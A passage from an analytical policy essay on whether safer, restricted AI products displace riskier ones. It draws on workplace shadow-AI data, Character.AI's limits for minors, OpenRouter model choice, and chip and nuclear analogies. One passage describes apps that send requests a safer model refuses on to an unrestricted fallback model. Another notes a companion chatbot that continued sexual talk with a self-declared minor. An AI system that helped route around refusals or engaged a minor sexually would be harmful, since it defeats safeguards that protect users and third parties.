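The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off a user by closing an account. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at certain chokepoints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. American law also wouldn't reach the developers of the best open-weight models, which are Chinese.

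Attackers use substitutes too. If an ordinary model is good enough to break into a badly protected company, a criminal has little reason to seek out Mythos. Keeping Mythos away from criminals still matters for well-protected targets, but it doesn't help organisations that haven't installed last year's security updates.

### How long the head start lasts

The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or as early as December 2026, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards.

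A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it, because a flaw that they repair stays repaired after attackers catch up. Suppose defenders fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month. This is how many they would have fixed by the time the head start ended:

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Nine-month head start | Eighteen-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 60% |
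| 10% | 61% | 85% |
| 20% | 87% | 98% |

The shares are invented, and the table ignores new flaws in new code. But it shows that raising the monthly share from 5 to 10 percent helps about as much as doubling the head start. Anthropic can't do much about how quickly its rivals improve, but it can pay for more people to check and repair code. On these numbers, a supplier that gives away $100 million in credits for scanning and $4 million to software maintainers may be giving the maintainers too small a share, although partners can also use the credits to write repairs.

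Hurrying maintainers also has risks. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If Anthropic publishes the details after 30 days whether or not maintainers have fixed the flaws, attackers will learn about the unfixed ones.

A few months' lead over open-weight models would be much less useful for defense in biology than in cybersecurity. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can protect people against a new virus that quickly. Supervision of access to dangerous biological capabilities would therefore have to remain effective for much longer than supervision of access to hacking capabilities.

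### Who can't get in

Few organisations got early access to Mythos Preview. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it, and that the June expansion brought the total with access to more than 200 companies and governments. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme had reached, at best, about one in a thousand of them.

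Admitting more people makes vetting harder. Anthropic can look closely at 200 well-known organisations. Suppose instead that 100,000 apply and 1 percent are attackers. A check that is right 95 percent of the time for both groups would stop 950 attackers and admit 50, but it would also turn away 4,950 honest applicants. A stricter check would admit fewer attackers but would probably reject more honest applicants.

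The honest applicants who fail are less likely to be banks than independent researchers, small firms in countries the supplier knows little about, or volunteers with no employer to vouch for them. The June executive order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. That should help some Americans, but not hospitals in other countries, such as Kenya.

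Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He replied that governments could set the rules for access, as they do for shops that sell alcohol. He also doubted that open release would spread power more evenly, since handcuffs, when they became widely available, mostly helped the police, who are the ones allowed to arrest people. This argument is convincing for something like software that monitors employees, which workers can't easily use on their bosses. It is less convincing for a tool that finds security flaws, because a small charity can use one to protect itself just as a bank can, and the charity is less able than the bank to hire an expert instead.

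Many people who can't get supervised access can make do with a public product such as Claude Security. But Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, so a researcher who needs more and fails the vetting may well turn to an open-weight model, where no one logs their use.

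## Whether users switch to the approved product

Many people who have an approved AI product keep using an unapproved one as well. The best evidence about them comes from workplaces, because many employers have recently bought an official AI tool and can see some of what their staff do.

### Company and personal accounts

An employee can often reach the same chatbot through a personal account or a company one. The company account gives the employer more control over who uses the chatbot and what happens to the data. Netskope, a security company that monitors its customers' network traffic, reported in its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* that the share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 78 to 47 percent between October 2024 and October 2025, while the share on company accounts rose from 25 to 62 percent. The share using both rose from 4 to 9 percent.

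The number of AI users also tripled, so that result is weaker evidence of a successful substitute than it looks. The table starts with 100 AI users and applies Netskope's shares. The first column adds up to 99 because of rounding.

| Accounts used | People at the start | People a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 74 | 114 |
| Both | 4 | 27 |
| Company only | 21 | 159 |

The number of people using a personal account therefore rose from 78 to 141 (47 percent of 300), even though their share fell.

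The displacement ratio depends on what would have happened without the move to company accounts. If AI use would have tripled anyway, with the same shares of users on personal and company accounts as before, 234 people would have used personal accounts and 75 company ones. In that case, the move added 111 company users and removed 93 personal users, a ratio of 0.84. If nobody new would have started using AI at work without the company accounts, the move added 161 company users and 63 personal users, a ratio of −0.39. The first assumption is probably closer to the truth, but Netskope's data fit both because it had no comparison group of employers who didn't offer accounts.

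Even the figure of 141 is rough, because Netskope writes about the average organisation while its charts show medians. The number of users can triple in a typical organisation without tripling overall. Netskope also sells software for controlling employees' use of AI, so it has a reason to present shadow AI as a continuing problem.

Prompts rose sixfold, to 18,000 a month in a typical organisation, so each user sent about twice as many as the year before. Detected violations of data rules, such as pasting confidential source code into a chatbot, doubled to 223 a month, so the rate per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Netskope thinks the true increase in violations was larger, because half of organisations can't enforce data rules for AI and so miss some violations. But they presumably missed some the year before too, so the true increase could have been larger or smaller than Netskope's figure.

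This was also an easy test for a substitute, because an employee who moves from a personal ChatGPT account to a company one can keep much the same model, and the employer pays for it. Users would give up a lot more by switching to an AI agent that has to wait for approval.

### A plateau in 2026

In newer data, Netskope finds that the move away from personal apps stopped around March 2026 and then slightly reversed (Canzanese, *Beyond Shadow AI*, 2026). By July, 56 percent of AI users used only company apps, 30 percent used only personal apps and 14 percent used both. These figures aren't directly comparable with Netskope's earlier ones, because the new report counts weekly users instead of monthly ones and covers a different set of customers.

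Gomez (2026), in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks*, reports a similar finding from Akamai, another security company, that nearly half of workplace AI conversations go through personal accounts. Netskope thinks employers have stopped trying to move everyone to company apps and now put limits on the personal ones.

The tools employees use have become more powerful. Use of Claude Code and Codex, two agents that write and run code, rose within a year from under 1 percent of organisations to 75 and 58 percent respectively. In the average organisation, cases in which an AI system returned data that the user wasn't allowed to see rose from 12 to 31 a week. Netskope attributes this to agents and to the growing number of connections between AI systems and company data. An approved tool is more likely than a personal chatbot to have such connections, so an employer that persuades everyone to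 switch could end up with more of this kind of risk.

Network records probably miss a lot of personal use. Netskope found that only 20 percent of people who use company AI (14 of every 70) also use a personal app. But Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries early in the year, and 88 percent of those with company AI said they also used personal tools for work. Someone who uses a personal tool once a month may count in Gartner's figure but will usually be missing from a weekly count. Phones and home computers probably explain much of the remaining gap, since employers generally can't monitor them. Some of the apparent switch to company accounts may be employees moving their personal chatbot use to their phones.

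### Why workers keep their own tools

Estimates of how many workers use unapproved AI vary, and most come from surveys by companies with something to sell. Thomson Reuters found 34 percent among professionals in 2026. The security company BlackFog found 49 percent among British and American employees, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). A Cybernews survey described in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* found 59 percent among Americans.

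*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a much larger 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide. Among workers who used AI, 70 percent used free public tools and 42 percent used tools from their employer. Forty-four percent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61 percent had avoided revealing that they used it. An employer who asks workers whether they use AI will therefore undercount those who do.

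Companies often have no approved product for employees to switch to. Fortune (2025) describes a study by MIT's Project NANDA in which only 40 percent of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while employees at more than 90 percent regularly used personal tools for work. Many official projects were still stuck in trials.

Workers who have an approved tool mostly say that their personal tools are faster or can do more. In Gartner's Australian survey (2026), 86 percent of people whose employers expected them to use AI also used personal tools, either to be more efficient or to do more complex tasks. In Gartner's global survey, people who used both personal and company tools were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only company tools. This suggests why workers see little reason to give up their personal tools, though it doesn't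 prove that those tools are better, since enthusiasts may use more tools and also get more out of each one.

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, including eight whose employers prohibited generative AI. Some of the eight used it secretly rather than lose the boost to their productivity, which mattered more to them because ordinary software takes them longer to use. One participant with some authority over colleagues had "turned a blind eye" to secret use and expected to keep doing so.

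Managers break the rules too. A survey by the technology company TrustedTech found that 65 percent of decision-makers used unapproved AI, compared with 31 percent of employees below them, according to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*. An engineer whose boss uses an unrestricted agent to meet deadlines is unlikely to wait for approvals.

### What blocking achieved

Nine in ten of the organisations in Netskope's first report blocked at least some AI apps. The number of AI apps Netskope tracked grew from 317 to more than 1,600 over the year, but the number the average organisation used rose only from six to eight. Netskope concludes that blocking has generally been very effective.

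The growth in available apps is weak evidence for that, because most people need only a few chatbots and would probably have ignored nearly all of the 1,300 new apps anyway. Netskope's count of blocked apps is stronger evidence. The average organisation blocked ten apps, and Netskope counts a block only if it stopped somebody who was trying to use the app. So employees at a typical organisation tried at least ten apps that they couldn't open, compared with eight that they could. In the 1 percent of organisations that used the most apps, where Netskope says controls were looser, the number of apps used rose from 47 to 89. Those organisations may differ in other ways, such as employing more programmers.

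Forty-three percent of organisations blocked DeepSeek, but a block doesn't show what users did next. They might have used the company's chatbot, given up, or opened DeepSeek on a phone. As with the Italian block of ChatGPT, the restriction covers only the connections that the organisation imposing it controls.

AI features inside ordinary software are harder to block than standalone AI apps, because blocking them would mean blocking software that people need for other reasons. Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* reports that 64 percent of users in Netskope's European data used AI apps directly, but 95 percent used apps with AI features built in.

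### Companion chatbots for teenagers

Office workers can do most of the same tasks with a company account. But teenagers who used Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with characters other users have created, lost the main thing they came for when it closed open-ended chat to everyone under 18 in late November 2025. Several families had sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

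Character.AI offered teenagers Stories in place of open chats. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) describes a choose-your-own-adventure format in which teenagers pick characters and a genre and make choices as the plot unfolds. They could still make videos and streams with the characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, but they could no longer tell a character about a bad day.

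Teenagers on Reddit were angry, relieved or both. KnowTechie mentions one who was mad about the change but happy that their addiction might finally end. Some users may therefore want to use a product less even while they keep using it, and stopping altogether could be better for them than switching to a good substitute.

Nobody seems to have measured where the teenagers went, but some probably stayed on Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the platform, says that they could easily sign up with a false age and that, anecdotally, they still got in. The company's records would list these teenagers as adults, making the restriction look more successful than it was.

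Others may have moved to rival services. *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about romance with AI, includes a community called CharacterAIrunaways, complaints about filters, and requests for a good alternative. These posts show that some users of companion apps look for less restricted ones, but the posters weren't necessarily minors.

A narrower restriction might have kept more teenagers on the supervised service. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, some users supported limits on sexual content but objected to also losing the comfort and creative play. Restricting only sexual content requires filters that work. One user in the study told a chatbot that they were underage, and it continued using sexual language.

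A Chinese rule that took effect in July 2026 forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their companion apps, and users grieved for the characters they lost, according to *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026). Users have fewer alternatives when a rule removes several big suppliers at once than when one company withdraws its app, though some might switch to smaller or foreign apps.

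Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) says the service will close if nobody makes a workable offer. The restriction on minors probably wasn't the main cause of the bankruptcy. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Bot Mutiny's summary of Koebler's reporting, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), says the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million.

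Character.AI lost goodwill as it tried to save money. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes users protesting advertisements, usage limits, a smaller choice of models and frustrating guardrails. When a supplier makes its product safer and worse at the same time, users may blame the safety measures for every change they dislike.

### How developers choose between models

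Software developers who build apps on AI models can switch more easily than most users, sometimes by changing a line of code. Many of them use OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models through one interface, so its records show which models developers choose when alternatives are readily available.

*State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic (a token is a word or part of one). Across models, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were expensive and heavily used, while open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek handled large volumes of cheaper work.

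Better models tend to cost more, which hides the effect of price on use. Suppose one model is twice as good as another, costs twice as much and is equally popular. Comparing the two would show no link between price and use, even if half the customers of the expensive one would leave after a small price rise. A weak link between price and use across models therefore doesn't show that a safer model could raise its price by 10 percent and keep almost all its users.

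The data suggest that many developers will pay for quality when the work is important, so a safer model that works just as well but costs somewhat more has better prospects than a cheap one that is noticeably worse. Developers who have to pay for accidents, like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, may even count safety as part of quality.

Whether users switch depends on more than price and quality. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) studied companies that host open-weight models and found that they charged fairly similar prices for the same model but differed a lot in speed, compatibility and how much text they could handle. A safer model could lose customers just because it is slow. The paper also found that demand was concentrated in a few families of models and persisted from one version to the next. That makes it harder for a new safer model to win customers, but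 should help it keep them once it is popular.

*Demand for LLMs* (2025) tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter. It distinguishes substitution between models from market expansion, in which a model adds to total use, and from *multihoming*, in which an app uses several models at once. A safer model could become very popular through market expansion and multihoming without replacing much use of other models.

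Multihoming (using more than one model) could also leave the most dangerous requests with the riskiest model. OpenRouter lets developers name a fallback model for some situations. A developer could also write a program that sends every request to a safer model first and passes any it refuses to an unrestricted one. Suppose the safer model handles 90 of every 100 requests, but the other ten would cause 60 percent of the harm. The safer model then replaces 90 percent of the unrestricted model's use but prevents at most 40 percent of the harm. The displacement formula would overstate the benefit if h_r were the average harm of all 100 requests, because the 90 displaced requests are less harmful than average.

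Needless refusals make this more likely. A developer whose app keeps failing on harmless questions has a good reason to add the fallback, which will then also answer the questions that the safer model was right to refuse.

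## Whether companies and governments build less

Switching users to a safer product makes future systems less dangerous only if companies and governments respond by building fewer risky ones. Suppose most users of the overnight programming system switch to the version that waits for an engineer. The supplier now earns a lot of money from a popular product, and it can spend that money on a system that needs no engineer at all. A government that wants its own hacking tools may never have been a customer, so the switch may not affect what it builds.

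### How a pleasant chatbot raised money

People who doubt that builders will respond this way often point to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a training method. A language model that has only learned to continue text is awkward to use, since it may answer a question with more questions. To fix this, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers the second model rates highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, wanted a basic way to make AI do what people want before anyone tackled harder safety problems, but the method also made chatbots much easier to sell.

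OpenAI used human feedback to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January, and Google and Microsoft were soon competing to catch up or get ahead. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued early in 2023 that ChatGPT had by itself led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that human feedback was mostly responsible.

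Christiano disagreed, mainly about how much credit human feedback deserved. He thought developers could have got nearly the same result by training the model to imitate good answers. In his view, ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and few people had noticed how good language models already were. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He guessed that his own work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

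The two came closer to agreeing after Habryka explained that he meant $10 billion out of total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, and thought that releasing ChatGPT had sped up AI development by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go disproportionately into general AI.

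Microsoft's Bing chatbot then provided a rough test. It behaved so badly in February 2023 that Habryka called it economically unviable, and there was some reason to think Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. If so, imitation was a worse alternative than Christiano believed. Others in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

Even Habryka's estimate comes to less than four months, so this is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. But both men were guessing about a single product a few months after the release. A whole industry of safe and useful products could bring in far more money.

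Christiano also doubted that holding back useful products would help much, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest faster once they realised their mistake. He would rather see the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since developers who are already spending heavily have less room to speed up suddenly. On this view, some of the money that safer products bring in would have been spent on AI later anyway.

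### Who sells the safer product

A safer product's effect on the funding of dangerous systems depends on who sells it. Suppose customers spend R dollars on the safer product, and its seller puts a share f_s of that into developing dangerous systems. Each dollar also takes d dollars of sales from riskier products, whose sellers would have put a share f_r into the same kind of work. The change in funding is

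R × (f_s − d × f_r)

which has the same form as the formula for total harm, except that d now counts dollars of sales instead of hours of use.

Suppose every seller spends 30 percent of revenue on dangerous development and d is 0.6. Then $1 billion in sales of the restricted programming system raises funding for dangerous systems by $120 million, even though the restricted system has displaced a lot of risky use. When all sellers spend the same share, funding falls only if d is above 1, which can happen if the restricted version is cheap. At half the price, each dollar buys twice as many hours and displaces $1.20 of spending on the unrestricted version, so $1 billion in sales lowers funding by $60 million. If the restricted system's seller spends nothing on dangerous development, funding falls by $180 million even at the original price.

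Some of the best restricted products so far have come from the companies that also build the most powerful systems. For example, someone who pays for Anthropic's Fable presumably helps fund the next Mythos. The company announced new versions of both together in November 2026. A non-profit such as LawZero could keep f_s near zero, but it has far less money.

Current sales don't limit spending very tightly. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion in combined capital spending for the year, much of it for AI. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. The Next Web reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were investing more than their businesses brought in after running costs. Both companies also have large advertising businesses that would survive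 a bad year for AI agents.

These companies are building for the customers they expect to have. If a substitute took a tenth of the market for unrestricted agents next year, their plans might barely change. For the plans to change much, the companies or their investors would have to believe that the big profits of the 2030s will come from restricted products too.

### Having something to lose

The usual reply is that a company earning well from restricted products becomes more careful, because an accident or government intervention could end its sales. A start-up with no customers doesn't have that worry and can risk everything on one dangerous project. The US order that took Anthropic's two best models off the market in June 2026 cost the company about three weeks of sales, but it would have mattered much less to a laboratory that sold nothing.

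A profitable restricted business seems to give a company good reason to avoid riskier projects, at least when the risks are ordinary. Suppose the business is worth $500 billion, and a riskier project has a 20 percent chance of adding $100 billion to that and a 10 percent chance of destroying the company. The expected gain is $20 billion and the expected loss is $50 billion, so the company should not pursue the project.

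But if the project might add $5 trillion, the expected gain is $1 trillion and the expected loss is still only $50 billion. The existing business then hardly affects the decision. People who think superintelligence would be worth trillions won't give it up to protect a good business in programming tools. The calculation also leaves out everyone else's losses, which a company has little reason to count.

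### Two kinds of stem cell

Scientists who like a safer tool may still use the old one alongside it. Stem cell research is a good test case because the substitute had clear advantages. Embryonic stem cells can turn into any tissue in the body, but obtaining them involves destroying an embryo. Reprogrammed cells, which scientists have made from ordinary human cells since 2007, have the same ability, but making them doesn't require an embryo. They also avoided the American funding restrictions on embryonic cells.

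*Democracy Derived?* (Scott, McCormick and colleagues, 2011) examined 2,086 papers to see whether reprogrammed cells were replacing embryonic ones. In 2008, 15 papers used reprogrammed cells, and three of those also used embryonic cells. By 2010 there were 161, of which 100 also used embryonic cells. So at most 61 could have replaced a study that used embryonic cells, and some of those would never have happened without the new method.

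Scott and colleagues also questioned 118 researchers at a conference. Those who used both kinds of cell mostly wanted the embryonic ones as a standard of comparison, and many already had them in their labs. Few outsiders had taken up the new method. Among senior scientists who published work with reprogrammed cells in 2008 and 2009, 55 had used them alongside embryonic cells and 14 had used them alone.

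Scott and colleagues concluded that reprogrammed and embryonic stem cells were complements, but allowed that scientists might just be checking the new cells before relying on them. Later counts give that explanation some support. *Recent Trends in Research with Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Guhr, Kobold and colleagues, 2018) reports that research on reprogrammed cells alone had overtaken research on embryonic cells by 2015. Embryonic research was still growing slightly, though.

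Medical treatments were slower to switch to reprogrammed cells. In *History and current status of clinical studies using human pluripotent stem cells* (2023), Kobold, Bultjer and colleagues counted 109 clinical studies. Most studies up to 2017 used embryonic cells and most later ones used reprogrammed cells, but embryonic cells were still used in about half overall. A June 2024 keyword search of trial registries, reported in *Comparative analysis of regulations and studies on stem cell therapies*, returned 164 results for reprogrammed cells and 73 for embryonic cells. Embryonic cells remain important for some diseases. Three of the five Parkinson's trials listed in *Parkinson's Disease Cell Transplantation Therapy* use them.

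The US National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of the country's medical research, says that its support for embryonic cell research has been roughly flat since 2019, while support for reprogrammed cells keeps rising (NIH, 2026). After almost twenty years, the substitute seems to have taken most of the growth, while the original has stayed at about the same level. If AI followed this pattern, laboratories would build a growing number of safer systems but continue to build dangerous ones at the present rate. That would be better than building dangerous systems at a growing rate, but the risk would still add up over the years.

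Counting studies may understate what reprogrammed cells achieved, because opponents mainly object to destroying embryos to start new cell lines, and Guhr and colleagues found that scientists were starting fewer of them. The NIH approved its last new line in December 2023. Reprogrammed cells may not have caused this decline, since scientists do most of their embryonic work with a few old lines that they can keep growing in the laboratory. With AI, the number of new dangerous systems that developers train likewise matters more than the number of people who study the existing ones.

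In January 2026, the NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines while it asked whether other methods could replace them. Health officials said in the announcement that newer technologies were making the old practice obsolete. Grassley (2026), a Republican senator, and others in Congress urged the agency to end applications for new lines permanently. The main society of stem cell scientists objected that reprogrammed cells can't do everything embryonic cells can, and that late-stage trials for diabetes and Parkinson's disease depend on embryonic cells (Progress Educational Trust, *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*). A substitute can evidently change what a government will fund before researchers agree that it is good enough.

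### The chips China didn't let in

The United States has tried something like substitution on a rival government. China wants to make its own AI chips instead of relying on the American company Nvidia. Some people in Washington hoped that selling China weaker American chips as a substitute would give it less reason to build its own chip industry.

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limits. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that was much better than many Americans had expected, the Commerce Department restricted the H20 too. Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion as a result, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025). In July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President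 Trump, and Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the H20.

This time China refused to let the chips in. That December the Trump administration offered the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. According to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, it did so partly because it worried that the Chinese company Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. The US government began considering export applications case by case in January 2026, and by May it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

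In July, Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. Each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Many went to Hong Kong, which didn't have enough electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*).

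By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, but Beijing was still withholding permission for large shipments. It also cites an earlier report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running them.

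Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress didn't say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

Chinese companies wanted American chips. By late October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that meets the export rules, with a total list price above $35 billion. The substitute suited the companies, but their government had other aims and controlled imports.

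A company with a profitable restricted product may be careful about accidents, but it will also fight rules that threaten its sales. Nvidia lost billions when the US government restricted its H20 chip, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, then spent months lobbying for permission to sell the H200.

### Arguments for and against selling

In August 2025, when the debate was still about Nvidia's H20, Brookings argued that American companies should sell China highly capable chips, though not the best ones. It reasoned that the harder it is for China to buy American chips, the more it will invest in its own, because a shortage gives Huawei a bigger market. Huawei also sells huge numbers of phones and other devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and customers there might buy everything from Huawei if its AI chips became nearly as good as Nvidia's.

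McGuire disagrees about Huawei. At the end of 2025 the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and Nvidia's and Huawei's own plans implied that the gap would grow to seventeen times by 2027. Huawei plans to make up for its weaker chips by making more of them. But even if it made 2 million in 2026, well above most estimates, they would provide only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's output, and the share would fall to 2 percent in 2027. On these figures, Huawei's progress is no reason to loosen the controls, and its difficulties suggest that the controls are working.

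McGuire calculates that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year until at least 2028 or 2029. Even the 600,000 in Hong Kong have more than twice the computing power of the largest data centre operating when McGuire wrote.

Imported chips would help China build AI even if they replaced Huawei's. Selling them would leave China with less computing power overall only if each one stopped China from making more than one equally powerful chip of its own. That could happen eventually if Huawei lost so many customers that it never caught up. For the first few years, though, the imports would mostly add to China's computing power, and Chinese laboratories would use them to train larger models.

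Later events have complicated both sides' arguments. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. China was then offered the H200 and restricted that too. It may be holding out for Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, but a real wish for independence now looks at least as likely. Brookings may well be right that a shortage helps Huawei. Beijing seems to agree and has maintained part of the shortage itself, so Washington can't end it just by offering to sell chips.

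The policy was also a poor test of whether governments will accept something safer, because the weaker chips aren't any safer. The United States held back its best chips to stay ahead of China, but a developer with enough H200s and enough time can train much the same models as on newer chips. American policy also changed so often that a cautious buyer would have hesitated anyway. In under a year, Washington restricted the H20, promised to license it again and then offered the H200, which it had previously barred. Beijing's behaviour shows that a government may turn down a useful product to avoid depending on a rival. We can infer little from it about how Beijing would treat a safer AI system that it could run on its own computers without anyone's permission.

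### Atoms for Peace

Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, was an older and larger experiment in offering governments a peaceful version of a dangerous technology. Countries would get help with nuclear power, medicine and research. In return, they were to use that help only for peaceful purposes and, as the system developed, to let inspectors check. In principle, a government that wanted electricity and prestige from nuclear science could get both without building a bomb.

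The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that civil nuclear help tended to have the opposite effect. Countries that received it were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to end up with them. This was true even of help that sounds innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance doesn't exist. India, the best-known example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

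A country that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civil help, so some of the correlation could come from weapons plans leading to civil help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found very little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons explained who got help. The correlation therefore reflects civil help as governments actually gave it, often for reasons other than preventing the spread of weapons.

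Fuhrmann's article drew a published response from Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Miller (2017) later made a broader challenge in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Of the more than 15 countries that have pursued the bomb since the first power reactor started up in the 1950s, only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan began doing so after starting an energy programme, according to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017). This count doesn't settle the matter alone, because most countries never had an energy programme, but it shows that countries pursuing weapons didn't usually start with power reactors.

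Miller's two reasons are that an energy programme attracts monitoring that can expose a weapons project, and that it gives other countries something to take away. In the mid-1970s, for example, the United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's power reactors, and South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. The second reason extends the argument about companies with something to lose to governments. The leverage seems to have worked better in South Korea's case than with companies because the threat was specific and came from a supplier the country badly needed.

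Fuhrmann and Miller may both be partly right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann looked at agreements to provide help, which can include training and research reactors for countries that never build a power station. Miller looked at energy programmes, which are large, expensive and hard to hide. Help that teaches skills and then ends could make weapons easier to build, while a power station that needs foreign fuel and parts gives its suppliers influence for decades.

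If that is right, supervised access to AI is more promising than a one-off gift of a model, because it gives the supplier a similar continuing influence. But peaceful and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear power. A power reactor can't explode like a bomb, whereas the same AI model can repair a hospital's software or attack it.

The influence Miller describes comes from dependence, which Beijing seems to have been avoiding in Hong Kong. A supplier also loses this influence when its customers can go elsewhere. A policy brief from the Belfer Center, based on Miller's article, warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry has left the United States less able to use trade to discourage weapons programmes. American AI companies could lose influence in the same way if good Chinese models became available everywhere.

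### Profit, independence and fear of a rival

Profit is the easiest of the three motives for a substitute to satisfy. A company that mainly wants to make money can do so with restricted products, as long as customers pay about as much for them and competitors don't take those customers with something riskier. These conditions are hard to meet where buyers already prefer agents. Even if they are met, a company that expects superintelligence to be worth far more than anything it sells now would still have a reason to build it, and could use the profits from restricted products to fund that work.

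A government that wants independence needs a system it can run itself. A supplier could provide one by handing over the model or by helping the country build its own restricted system. Either would give the government much more independence than an account on a foreign company's servers. But the government could then remove the restrictions, and outsiders might not know. A consortium of countries might compromise by sharing control of the off switch, though each member would still have to trust the others not to use it.

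Fear of a rival is even harder to address with safer substitutes. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units if its rival has a dangerous AI system and it doesn't, and puts the combined expense and accident risk of building one at 20 units. If having its own system would prevent the whole loss, the government will build one whenever it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that its rival is building one.

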